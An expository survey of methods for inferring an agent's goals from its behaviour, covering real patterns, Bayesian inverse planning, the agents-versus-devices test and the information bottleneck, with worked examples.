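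Churchland accepts that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour well, but expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will stop talking about beliefs altogether. Dennett calls this a hunch, and adds that a more accurate system may be too cumbersome to use. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks this understates Churchland's position, since Churchland wants a complete explanation and has no reason to accept errors for the sake of convenience. But Champagne still sides with Dennett, because other sciences also accept some error for convenience. Astronomers use Newton's laws to summarise the positions of the planets, and they do not regard a catalogue of every position as a better theory.

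### Is a shorter description enough?

Millhouse objects that compression is too weak a test, because it ignores the work an interpreter does. To see chess moves in the Game of Life, an interpreter needs a scheme that assigns streams of gliders to moves. With enough ingenuity, someone could invent a scheme that turned a stone's vibrations into a game of chess. The game might be easy to describe, but the scheme would have to match each state of the stone to a position one by one, so it would contain the whole game. Millhouse's example of a spurious pattern, in an article from the Santa Fe Institute, is a brain scan of a dead salmon.

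His 2021 paper "Really Real Patterns" proposes to repair this by measuring the scheme as well. The shorter the program that can carry out the interpretation, the better the system fits the pattern. The scheme will be simple if physical states that count as the same move resemble one another and differ from those that count as other moves. The stone fails this test, but the chess computer on the grid passes because one fixed code covers the whole game. This also gives a reason to distrust an account of someone's goals that reinterprets their actions whenever they do something unexpected.

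Millhouse's other paper, *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), disputes the idea that a high-level model is a compressed description of fine-grained behaviour. He argues that this idea does not fit the way data scientists work, and that defenders of real patterns will have to revise their research programme. For example, if the chess computer's moves are not a compressed copy of what the cells do, then Dennett's dot frames do not by themselves justify calling its goals real.

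In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) raises a different objection to the test. He points out that anyone can divide a data set into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways, and that scientists often find several of these useful. Measurements of sea level show a bulge of about 20 km at the equator, caused by the Earth's rotation; "hills" and "valleys" of up to about 150 m, caused by uneven gravity; and much smaller differences caused by tides, winds and currents. The bulge is the simplest pattern and leaves the largest remainder.

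McAllister then imagines a cause that leaves the same trace in two experiments, while the other influences on the data change. In one experiment the trace gives the shortest description, and in the other a pattern with no cause of its own gives a shorter one. Whether a pattern compresses the data therefore depends on the noise around it, which has nothing to do with whether the pattern has a cause. For example, the β = 1 agent's preference for room B influenced all 100 of its choices without shortening the message. McAllister concludes that every pattern is evidence of something in the world. That may be true, but it doesn't help much in finding a goal, because an observer also needs a way to tell which patterns come from the goal. A tired man's choices, for example, show both what he wants and how tired he is.

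James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to make the test stricter by requiring that a real pattern predict new observations and that no more economical pattern do the same job. McAllister objects that this leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that they give no reason to expect only one. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman also stresses that real objects show up in more than one kind of measurement. The last doubters accepted that atoms exist when several independent methods gave the same value for Avogadro's number, whereas gliders in the Game of Life appear in only one kind of data, the states of the cells. An observer who thinks an agent wants something could likewise check whether the same goal explains its choices, what it says and what it looks for.

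In The Bactra Review, the statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out that Dennett's receiver has to reproduce each frame exactly. If the receiver only had to reproduce the kind of process that made the frame, a random frame would have a very short description. The 50% frame would need only an instruction to toss a coin 900 times. Shalizi also pointed to James Crutchfield's method for building the smallest model that predicts a signal as well as the signal's own past allows. The method groups together histories that give the same probabilities for what comes next. Shalizi and Crutchfield later proved that this model is unique, apart from some cases with probability zero. Shalizi declined to say what this meant for Quine or Dennett.

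It does not show that either Brown or Jones is right, since both knowingly accept more errors than the best model would make. Where they disagree and neither is more accurate, the best model would give their predictions equal probability. A unique model of behaviour also need not contain a goal. For the optimal agent in the two rooms, the smallest model that predicts its actions from its current room is the same two-entry table that the earlier device followed without wanting anything.

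## Deciding between a goal and a mechanism with Bayes' rule

A two-entry table can leave the same record as an agent with a goal, but an observer can still use Bayes' rule to compare how well a goal and a mechanism would have predicted that record. The observer gives each hypothesis a starting probability (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of the record if that hypothesis is true (the likelihood), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 (the posterior).

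### Planning in reverse

Cognitive scientists who use Bayes' rule to find a goal call the method *inverse planning*. The observer lists the goals an agent might have, works out how a nearly rational agent would pursue each one, and computes how probable each goal makes the path that the agent took:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose an observer of the two rooms knows that the agent has β = 2 and that the reward is in one of the rooms. The agent starts in A, moves to B and then stays there twice. If the reward is in B, the agent took the better action each time, and the path's probability is 0.73³, or 0.39. If the reward is in A, it took the worse action each time, and the probability is 0.27³, or 0.02. The path is therefore 20 times as likely if the reward is in B. An observer who first thought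 the two rooms equally likely is now 95% sure that the reward is in B, while one who first thought A nine times as likely as B is 69% sure.

In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe compared a model that reasons in this way with people's judgements. Sixteen people watched a cartoon mouse run to a piece of cheese from four different places in a box. In one condition it always ran fairly directly, and in the other it first ran to an unmarked spot in the middle. After each run, people rated which of two routes the mouse would take from a new starting place. Those who saw the detours expected the direct route at first, then grew more confident of a detour with every run. The model's predictions changed similarly, because its prior favoured the simple goal of reaching the cheese, but each detour was more probable if the mouse also wanted to pass through the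 middle.

The same model reproduced a finding about infants. Gergely, Csibra and colleagues had shown infants a shape that jumped over an obstacle to reach another object. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer if the shape still took the curved path than if it went straight, as though they had expected the straight path. Infants who had first seen the shape make the same jump with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at both paths. In the model, a jump with no obstacle to clear is evidence that the curved route is part of the goal.

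### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) ran a larger test in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They told 16 people that the small circles they would see moving on a grid of 17 by 9 squares were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three marked places. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In the models, every step until the alien arrived carried a penalty proportional to the step's length, and the alien chose its steps by the Boltzmann rule.

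What an observer can infer from a path depends on the other paths the agent could have taken. If the wall was solid, the alien had to go around it to reach either goal A, in the upper right, or goal B, in the lower right. If the wall had a gap, an alien that wanted B would probably have gone through it. Viewers who saw the alien go around the wall despite the gap gave B a much lower probability than when the wall was solid, although the path was the same.

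Baker and colleagues tried three sets of assumptions about goals, and a rule of thumb that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched up to four complete paths and then predicted the alien's route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's judgements.

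| Assumption about the goal | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first experiment is weak evidence for inverse planning on its own, because the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model. Their predictions differed mainly when the alien's latest steps fit both goals, A and B. Viewers remembered that it had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb made them about equally likely. The third experiment distinguished the models much more clearly. People expected a detour more strongly when the earlier detours had been long and when the alien had passed through the same spot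 from several starting places, and only the subgoal model predicted this.

Different assumptions matched people's answers best in different experiments, which a sceptic could object to. Baker and colleagues suggest that viewers chose the kind of goal that suited what they saw. In support, they calculated how probable each model made the animations, without using anyone's answers. In all three experiments, the model that made the animations most probable also matched people's answers best.

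The assumptions about goals also changed how rational the aliens appeared. The fixed-goal model fitted the first experiment best with β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β = 2. A sudden turn could count as a change of goal in the changing-goal model, but had to count as an error in the fixed-goal model. An observer who considers too few possible goals will tend to underestimate the agent's rationality.

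A list that is too long is also a problem, because enough subgoals can explain any path. Bayes' rule limits this by making subgoals share their prior probability. In the third experiment the grid had 136 squares. Suppose an observer gives a 40% chance to there being no subgoal and divides the other 60% equally among the squares. Each possible subgoal then starts with 0.44%, about a ninetieth of the simple goal's probability. If the observer sees one path that is ten times as probable with a particular subgoal as without it, the simple goal is still more probable, but a second such path makes the subgoal slightly more probable.

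These correlations measure agreement with people, who may be wrong about real agents. The viewers also knew from the instructions that they were watching something with a goal. Baker and colleagues sketched an extension in which the observer would first decide whether the motion was intentional or inanimate, and then infer the particular goal.

### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed such a comparison for an artificial observer. The system under study receives an input and gives an output at each step. A *device* is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next output, given the inputs and outputs so far. To describe the system as an *agent*, the observer specifies a utility function and a model of the environment, then works out which actions would yield the most utility.

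Whether a goal or a mechanism gives the simpler description depends on the system. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it "wants to reach the ground" does not. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues' most telling example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the current position without searching ahead, but its goal is still much shorter to state than its mechanism, as with chess.

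The observer does not know which device or which agent to consider, so each class makes its prediction as a weighted average, or mixture, of its members' predictions:

M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d × d(y|x), summed over the devices d

M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u × π_u(y|x), summed over the utility functions u

Here d(y|x) and π_u(y|x) are the probabilities that one device, or an agent with utility function u, gives to the whole series of outputs. The weights w are prior probabilities, and add up to 1 within each class. If the observer starts with even odds between the classes, Bayes' rule gives

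P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_g(y|x) + M_d(y|x))

Agents make errors, so Orseau and colleagues give them an error rate, ε. At each step the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. It chooses evenly among best actions if there are several, and evenly among the others when it errs. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational agent, it makes a costly mistake as readily as a cheap one. The observer does not know ε either, and so averages the likelihood over every value from 0 to 1. If each situation offers one best action and one other, and the agent takes the best action k times out of T, the average is

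1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from T.

The coin-tosser places a system in each of the two rooms 50 times, and it moves from A and stays in B every time. The candidate goals are a reward in A and a reward in B, each with a weight of ½. Under the agent class, this record has a probability of 1/101. The device class treats the chance of moving as a separate unknown in each room, and averaging over its possible values gives 1/51 per room, or 1/2,601 for both. The odds favour an agent by 26 to 1, a probability of 96%. The record is more probable under the agent class because that class has one unknown error rate, while the device class has two unknown chances of moving. If the system instead stays wherever the coin-tosser puts it, the probability is still 1/2,601 under the device class, but only about 1 in 10³¹ under the agent class.

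The answer would still be 96% if the two-entry table had produced the first record. This is why Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective. It measures how well each kind of description serves a particular observer. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is not enough to judge whether a system has agency. That is an objection to treating the 96% as a fact about the system's internal workings, but not to using it to choose a method of prediction.

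Averaging over values of ε up to 1 includes agents that nearly always err. With only two actions, an agent that wants A and always errs explains the first record exactly as well as one that wants B and never errs. The observer would then be 96% sure of dealing with an agent but unable to tell which room it wanted. Requiring ε to be below ½ removes this problem. The problem is milder with more actions, because an agent that always errs spreads its choices over several wrong ones, so any particular path is unlikely.

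### Six paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. A device can detect only what is in the next square (a wall, nothing, or one of the balloons) and stores only its last move. It can therefore be in 24 possible contexts, and there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ ways to assign a move to each. An agent knows the whole map and wants to reach one of the balloons.

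They steered the triangle along six paths and calculated how well each class predicted each one. The table gives the negative log likelihood, −ln P, where P is the probability the class assigned to the path, so a smaller number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
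| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

On the straight path, the agent class is ahead by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to 9.9 bits, so a message describing the path would be 9.9 bits shorter if sender and receiver used the agent class's predictions instead of the device class's. The odds are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of the agent class. An observer who initially believed that devices were 940 times as common as agents would now be undecided.

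The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The agent class still won by 11.49, because no simple rule for reacting to the next square leads a device through the maze to that balloon. So an agent can be quite inefficient and still look like an agent if its destination is hard to reach by accident.

The wall-following path shows the opposite. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" covers almost everything the triangle did, though people may be tempted to say that it wants to avoid walls. Avoiding walls was not one of the four candidate goals, but adding it would probably have changed little. An agent that wanted only this would have no preference among the safe moves, so knowing its goal would be almost no help in predicting which one came next. A goal detailed enough to predict every turn would just restate the device's rule.

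An observer who simply guessed, giving each of the four moves a probability of ¼, would score 34.66 on the 25 steps of the circular path, better than the agent class. On the 100 random moves, the same guesser would score 138.63, better than both classes. Yet Orseau and colleagues' formula gives a 92% probability that the random mover is a device, because it compares only those two classes. A high posterior therefore means little unless the winning class also predicts well. One later measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, includes the comparison with guessing in its definition.

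For the path on which the triangle gave up on one balloon and went to another, Orseau and colleagues let the agent's goal change, as Baker and colleagues had done. At step t the agent keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a new one, so changes become less likely over time. This did not combine well with the exact average over ε, so they averaged over 50 evenly spaced values instead. Allowing changes adds at most ln 101 = 4.6 to the score of an agent that keeps the same goal for 100 steps, and a change at step 20 adds about 4.4. On this path, allowing changes improved the agent class's score from 92.14 to 30.30. Without them, the device class would have won easily with 64.49, and an observer would have concluded with great confidence that the triangle had no goal.

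Another kind of agent might fail the test in a similar way. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* mentions agents that try to keep visiting a wide range of situations and taking a wide range of actions. They can do as well as reward-maximising agents, though their behaviour varies far more. An observer who looks for a best action at every step would count much of that variation as error.

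### A longer list of goals

The experimenters made identification much easier by allowing only four goals. Suppose they had given equal weight to 100 possible destination squares, including the four with balloons. Each balloon's share of the prior would fall from a quarter to a hundredth, and the odds favouring a goal over a device, given the straight path, could drop from 940 to 1 to as low as 38 to 1. With 10,000 equally weighted goals, the odds could favour a device. The goal would also be less certain, since an agent heading for the square next to the balloon would have taken nearly the same path.

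The list of devices was narrow too. No device had information about its own location, while every agent had a map. The list left out, for example, a simple mechanism that followed a signal from the balloon, which might have predicted the straight path just as well. The results therefore show only that a goal beat one family of mechanisms, not mechanisms in general.

To avoid choosing the lists by hand, an observer could include every device that a computer program can describe. Orseau and colleagues consider Ray Solomonoff's prior, which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. If a computable rule generates the behaviour, the weighted mixture of programs soon predicts almost as well as that rule. They suggest that the observer could weight utility functions by length in the same way.

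### The interpreter problem

The list of all programs includes planners. One of them is an *interpreter*, which reads a description of a goal, works out the best action and performs it. Putting the interpreter in front of an agent's goal turns the agent into a device with the same behaviour. If the interpreter is 500 bits long, an agent with a 20-bit goal becomes a 520-bit device. The agent class can therefore never lead by more than 500 bits, however long the system pursues its goal.

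Five hundred bits would still be overwhelming evidence, but the limit depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for planning, the interpreter might take only 10 bits, and the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed 1,024 to 1. Two observers with different languages could watch the same system for ever, agree on every prediction and still disagree about how strongly the evidence favours an agent. An observer whose language makes human planning short to describe is a new version of Nozick's Martian.

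Orseau and colleagues' response is to charge programs for running time as well as length, using a *speed prior*, an idea due to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The version in Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, gives a program the weight

2^(−length) / running time

Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to the penalty as one more bit of program. A chess program that examines every sequence of four moves, with 35 legal moves each time, considers about 1.5 million sequences. If each takes one unit of time, this adds about 20 bits to the penalty. A device that contains an interpreter is now penalised for its planning, whereas one that simply reacts is not. Filan and colleagues also prove that the penalty does little harm to prediction in some cases. If a deterministic rule generates a series in polynomial time (time that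 grows no faster than some fixed power of the series' length), the number of prediction errors grows only with the logarithm of that length.

The time penalty often adds little to the interpreter's total, since planning that takes a thousand times as long adds only 10 bits. In a small, fixed world such as the two rooms, a program could also plan once, store the answer and look it up from then on. The penalty makes a large difference only where planning takes an enormous amount of time. The method is also impractical in this form, because nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly, and Filan and colleagues' version takes doubly exponential time to compute, which is too long for all but the shortest records.

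The speed prior also creates a bias in the other direction, towards seeing agents, as Orseau and colleagues point out. It penalises devices for their computing time but doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning. An observer can rewrite a device as an agent whose utility function rewards following the device's rule. This avoids the time penalty, so everything might start to look like an agent. Such rewriting is always possible for behaviour without randomness, if the observer may also choose the agent's beliefs. For this reason, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, doubt that behaviour alone can separate agents from other systems.

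Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving a utility function of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). This lowers the weight of a 20-bit goal such as "reach the blue balloon" by a further 20 bits, and that of a suspicious 1,000-bit goal that copies out a device's whole rule by a further 1,000. They offer the factor of 2 only as an example, and a different factor would change how borderline systems are classified. Their grid-world experiments used short lists of goals and simple rules, and did not test this correction or the speed prior.

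## The information bottleneck applied to behaviour

To compare agents with devices, an observer has to list goals and mechanisms, and the result depends on what the lists include. The *information bottleneck* needs neither list. An observer can use it to find which features of a situation an agent's behaviour depends on, without first guessing what the agent wants.

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) presents a general way to compress data. Its main example is speech. A recording contains far more information than a transcript of the words, so someone who cares only about the words can discard most of it. The transcript would not be enough to identify the speaker, because it leaves out the voice. In the older theory of lossy compression, an engineer had to specify in advance how much each kind of error mattered. Tishby and colleagues instead have the engineer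 choose a second variable, Y, and they treat information as relevant if it helps to predict Y.

If X is the original data and T is the summary, the method looks for the assignment of X to T that minimises

I(X;T) − κ × I(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about X, and I(T;Y) is the number of bits it gives about Y. With weight κ, one more bit about Y offsets κ more bits about X. (Tishby and colleagues call this weight β, but here β is the inverse temperature.) At κ = 0 the best summary puts everything into one group, and as κ rises the groups become finer.

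### Wallpaper in the two rooms

Suppose the two rooms also have wallpaper, and a coin toss decides at every step whether it is red or blue. If the agent is equally likely to be in either room, there are four equally likely situations, and identifying one takes 2 bits. Let Y be the optimal agent's next action, which is to move if it is in room A and stay if it is in room B. The table gives scores for four possible summaries, and the lowest score is best.

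| What the summary keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Room | 1 | 1 | 1 − κ |
| Room and colour | 2 | 1 | 2 − κ |

Keeping only the room is best whenever κ is above 1, and keeping nothing is best when κ is below 1. No value of κ makes the colour worth keeping. Given the same four situations, a decorator who took Y to be the roll of paper needed for a repair would keep the colour and drop the room.

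### How the algorithm finds the groups

With thousands of situations, nobody can score every possible summary. Tishby and colleagues proved that the best one satisfies three equations:

q(t|x) = q(t) × exp(−κ × D(p(y|x) || q(y|t))) / Z(x)

q(t) = Σ p(x) × q(t|x), summed over x

q(y|t) = Σ p(x) × q(t|x) × p(y|x) / q(t), summed over x

The probabilities marked p come from the data, and the method has to find those marked q. The first equation gives the probability of putting situation x into group t, and Z(x) makes these probabilities add up to 1. The other two give each group's size and its prediction about Y. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ p(y|x) × ln(p(y|x) / q(y|t)), which is zero if the group predicts exactly what the situation does and grows as the two predictions differ more.

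Each equation depends on the solutions to the others, so the algorithm starts from a guess and updates them in turn, repeatedly. Suppose the agent has β = 2, and so chooses the better action 73% of the time, with κ = 10 and two groups. The initial guess puts the red version of room A into group 1 with probability 60%, the blue version of A and the red version of B with 50%, and the blue version of B with 40%. After one round, the probability is 61% for both versions of A and 39% for both versions of B. Colour no longer affects these probabilities because the first equation depends on a situation only through its action probabilities, which are the same for both colours. In later rounds the probability for A rises to 71%, 86%, 96% and 98.5%, and it settles at 98.9%.

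It stops short of 100% because a little randomness in the assignment saves bits in the first term and weakens prediction very little. At κ = 5 the figure settles at only 73%. Below about 4.7, the two groups become identical and the summary keeps no information, whereas the threshold for the optimal agent was 1. The noisier the agent, the more weight the observer has to give to prediction before the summary holds any information about the room.

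The data don't determine that weight. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, call both the value of κ and the fixed exchange rate ad hoc choices. The algorithm can also stop at a poor answer. Tishby and colleagues proved that the rounds converge, but not that they always reach the same solution. In this example, the algorithm would never change an initial guess of 50% for every situation.

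The choice of κ matters less at high values. Shalizi and Crutchfield argue that, as κ grows without limit, two situations should share a group exactly when they give the same probabilities for Y. Statisticians call this grouping a minimal sufficient statistic, which *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) describes as the coarsest division of the data that loses no information about Y. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had arrived at essentially the same grouping while trying to explain what causation is.

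### Predicting an agent from its past

If an observer has only a series of actions, X can be the past and Y the future. Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, proved that in the limit of high κ the bottleneck then recovers the *predictive states* of Crutchfield's smallest predictive model. These states, which they call causal states, are the groups into which the model sorts histories. The observer must still give some weight to the length of the summary, because otherwise any finer grouping predicts equally well and nothing favours the smallest.

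One of the series on which Still and colleagues tested their algorithm can be restated as behaviour. An agent always stays put for one step after moving, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to move. Its last three actions contain about 2.25 bits of information. Only the most recent action helps to predict the next one, and recording whether it was a move takes 0.92 bits on average. The algorithm found the two states, having just moved or having just stayed put, and discarded the other 59% of the information.

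At a lower κ, the method gives a cruder account of the same behaviour. Suppose an agent repeats the cycle stay, stay, move, move. Predicting it perfectly takes four states (2 bits), one for each point in the cycle. A summary limited to 1 bit has two states, which show only whether the next two actions will be the same or different. Other behaviour is harder to compress without loss. Still and colleagues generated a series in which two coin tosses determine every third symbol, and found that three-symbol histories needed eight states. A four-state model was a third of the size and kept half the predictive information.

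These calculations assume that the observer knows the true probabilities. In a short record, chance regularities make the past look more informative than it is, so adding states always seems to help. Still and colleagues correct for this by applying a penalty for each state. With 100 observations and predictions made two steps ahead, the penalty is about 0.02 bits per state. The corrected method found the right number of states, two, for the agent that rests after moving.

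### Compressing an expert's situations

An observer who can also see the situations can compress those instead, and keep whatever predicts an expert's choices. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, asked how few groups of states a learner needs to do about as well as an expert whose reward it does not know. Ideally they would have minimised the number of groups plus a penalty for lost value, but they knew of no efficient way to do this. They minimised a substitute:

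H(T) + κ × average D(expert's policy in s || policy of s's group)

The average runs over the states the expert visits, giving less weight to later visits. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (Strouse and Schwab, 2016) introduces a variant that replaces I(X;T) with H(T), the entropy of the groups. The original score rewards randomness in assigning states to groups, as the 98.9% showed, while the variant puts each state wholly into one group. Abel and colleagues proved that a low score on the substitute also guarantees a limit on their original objective. But the guarantee is loose, and its limit on lost value rules nothing out once the average divergence reaches ½.

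Their algorithm begins by putting each state into a random group, then repeats three steps:

1. Move each state to the group with the largest value of ln(group's probability) − κ × D, where D compares the expert's policy in that state with the group's policy.
2. Recalculate each group's probability.
3. Set each group's policy to the average of the expert's policies in its states, weighted by how often the expert visits them.

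The logarithm in step 1 favours groups that are already large, so small groups tend to empty, and an empty group never fills again. The process stops when a round changes almost nothing.

Abel and colleagues tried this on an 11 by 11 grid divided into four rooms. The expert started in the bottom left corner and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. Its moves went sideways by accident 10% of the time, and it took a random action 5% of the time. They ran the algorithm 500 times with values of κ between 0 and 4. With one group, the learner's policy was worth about 0.45 less than the expert's. Two groups were nearly enough to match the expert, and the average loss was close to zero from about κ = 1. In the published maps, the algorithm used four groups at κ = 1, five at κ = 2 and nine at κ = 20, although all three groupings were good enough to solve the task. The four groups roughly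 corresponded to rules such as "move up here" and "move right here".

Abel and colleagues then applied the idea to the Atari game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Their neural network compressed four successive screens into 25 numbers, from which it predicted an expert program's action. Higher values of κ produced better play, though it never reached the expert's level. When they tried to rebuild the screens from these numbers, a κ of 2,048 preserved the position of the paddle and the shape of the bricks much better than a κ of 2. This gives an observer some idea of what the expert's choices depend on, although a κ that high puts little pressure on the network to discard anything.

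The groups are less useful if the task changes. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) objects that Abel and colleagues' compressed model can represent only the policies it learned from and cannot plan for new tasks. In the four rooms, for example, a learner that knew only that it was in the "move up" group could not find its way to a new reward in one square of that group.

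The proposed remedy is to make the groups predict action values (Q) instead of the expert's actions. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) also uses no expert, and compares situations by their rewards and by where each action leads. Both approaches suit a designer with access to the reward, but an observer trying to infer the reward cannot use it to choose the groups.

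### How much an action reveals about a goal

Goals enter the calculation directly when an experimenter can give the same agent different ones. Let G be the goal, A the action and S the state. Then I(A;G|S) is the average number of bits that an action reveals about the goal to someone who already knows the state. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, write it as

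I(A;G|S) = average D(π(a|s,g) || π₀(a|s))

where π₀ is the agent's policy averaged over its possible goals. They describe π₀ as the agent's habit, and the measure shows how far knowing the goal changes the behaviour from that habit. In the two rooms, suppose that the agent is equally likely to want A or B, and that the coin-tosser chooses where it starts. An optimal agent's first action reveals 1 bit, which settles the matter. The β = 2 agent's action reveals 0.16 bits, and an observer who guesses the goal from it will be wrong 27% of the time.

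Strouse and colleagues trained an agent, Alice, to help or hinder a second agent, Bob. Alice knew the goal, and Bob had to infer it by watching her. They added to her reward a multiple of I(A;G|S), the information her action gives about the goal when the state is known. The multiple was positive if Bob was a friend and negative if he was a rival. Alice never met Bob in training, but in two simple games he earned more after watching the Alice trained to reveal her goal and less after watching the one trained to hide it. If I(A;G|S) is zero, nobody can infer the goal better than chance from her actions alone, but even when it is high, a real observer may lack the skill to decode them.

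Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, penalised the same quantity for a different purpose, which was to make agents form habits that work for many goals and depart from them only where the goal makes a difference. In a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at each end of the crossbar, an agent needs to know its goal only at the junction, because it walks up the stem either way. If the stem takes nine steps, those actions reveal nothing about the goal and the tenth reveals 1 bit. The average of 0.1 bits a step doesn't show where the information is concentrated, so an observer with limited time should look for the junctions.

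The habits also helped the agents in unfamiliar places. Agents that Goyal and colleagues trained on mazes of two rooms solved nearly all mazes of ten small rooms, while agents trained without the penalty solved fewer than half. In another task, agents had to find an object in larger rooms than they had trained in. Agents trained with the penalty succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 36% for a standard agent and 24% for the same network without the penalty. Training with the penalty may therefore make an agent more capable but its goal harder to infer from most of its actions.

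An inequality named after the information theorist Robert Fano turns the number of bits into a minimum error rate. If there are n equally likely goals and the observer's data carry I bits about them, the probability P of guessing wrongly satisfies

h(P) + P × log₂(n − 1) ≥ log₂ n − I

where h(P) is the entropy of an event that has probability P. With 16 goals the observer starts with 4 bits of uncertainty, and if the behaviour reveals 1 bit, 3 remain. Since h(P) is at most 1 and log₂ 15 is less than 4, it follows that 1 + 4P ≥ 3, so the best guess is wrong at least half the time. (Solving the inequality exactly gives 51%.) It may be wrong far more often. If the 1 bit shows only which half of the list contains the goal, eight equally likely goals remain and the guess is wrong 87.5% of the time.

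The same formula gives the minimum amount of behaviour an observer needs. To identify an agent's goal from 16 candidates with 95% accuracy, an observer needs at least 3.5 bits. The β = 2 agent reveals 0.16 bits per action, so any observer must see at least 22 of its actions.

Calculating I(A;G|S), however, requires knowing what the agent would do under each goal. Strouse and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues knew this because they set the goals themselves. An observer watching a single agent with one fixed goal sees no variation in G, and has to use a model of how agents pursue goals to work out what the agent would do under other goals.

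### Why a partition is not an objective

An observer who doesn't know the agent's goals gets only a partition of situations from the bottleneck. In the two rooms, the bottleneck puts the two versions of A in one group and the two versions of B in another. The two-entry table, a reflex that happens to lead to B, yields the same partition as an agent that seeks B. The three equations use only how often each situation occurs and how probable each action is in that situation, so no value of κ can distinguish the table from the agent.

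An agent that wants to be in A yields the same partition. It does the opposite of the first agent in every situation, staying in A and leaving B, but its choices too depend on the room and not on the wallpaper. The groups' predictions, q(y|t), distinguish the two agents, but they only restate each agent's policy for groups of situations.

The agent may care about the wallpaper's colour even though the bottleneck drops it. Suppose the agent gains an extra 0.5 whenever the wallpaper is blue. The coin decides the colour whatever the agent does, so the bonus adds the same amount to the value of staying and of moving, and the agent's behaviour does not change. The bottleneck finds what the agent's choices depend on, which may be only part of what the agent cares about.

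Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, accept a similar limit in their use of information theory. They propose five measures of how intentional an action is, including how uncertain it is given the surroundings and how much past actions reveal about it (memory). They say their definitions are largely neutral about what the goals and plans are, and they do not treat any one measure as enough to establish intention. A person who paces to a plan and a clockwork toy that repeats stay, stay, move, move would both score 1 bit for memory.

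An observer can better distinguish the agent that seeks the reward from the reflex by varying more of the situation. Suppose a lamp shows which room holds the reward, and X includes the lamp as well as the room. The agent that seeks the reward moves when it is in A and the lamp shows B, or in B and the lamp shows A, so the bottleneck groups these two situations together. The reflex ignores the lamp, so its groups are still the two rooms. The agent's grouping therefore rules out the two-entry reflex, but a table with four entries, one for each combination of room and lamp, would produce the same grouping.

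## Behaviour as a trade-off between value and information

The information bottleneck identifies which features of a situation an agent's choices depend on, but doesn't measure what the agent gains by using them. Tishby and Polani include this gain in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*. Processing information uses a living organism's resources, so they expect an organism to accept a slightly worse result if it can process much less information. An agent's mistakes would then reflect how it weighs value against information processing, and an observer who knew that weighting could infer from the mistakes what each action is worth to the agent.

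### The price of a good choice

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun helped to develop a one-step version of this idea. Peng, Genewein and colleagues (2018), in *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling*, set it out compactly. In each state s, the agent chooses its policy to maximise

average Q(s,a) − (1/β) × D(π(a|s) || p(a))

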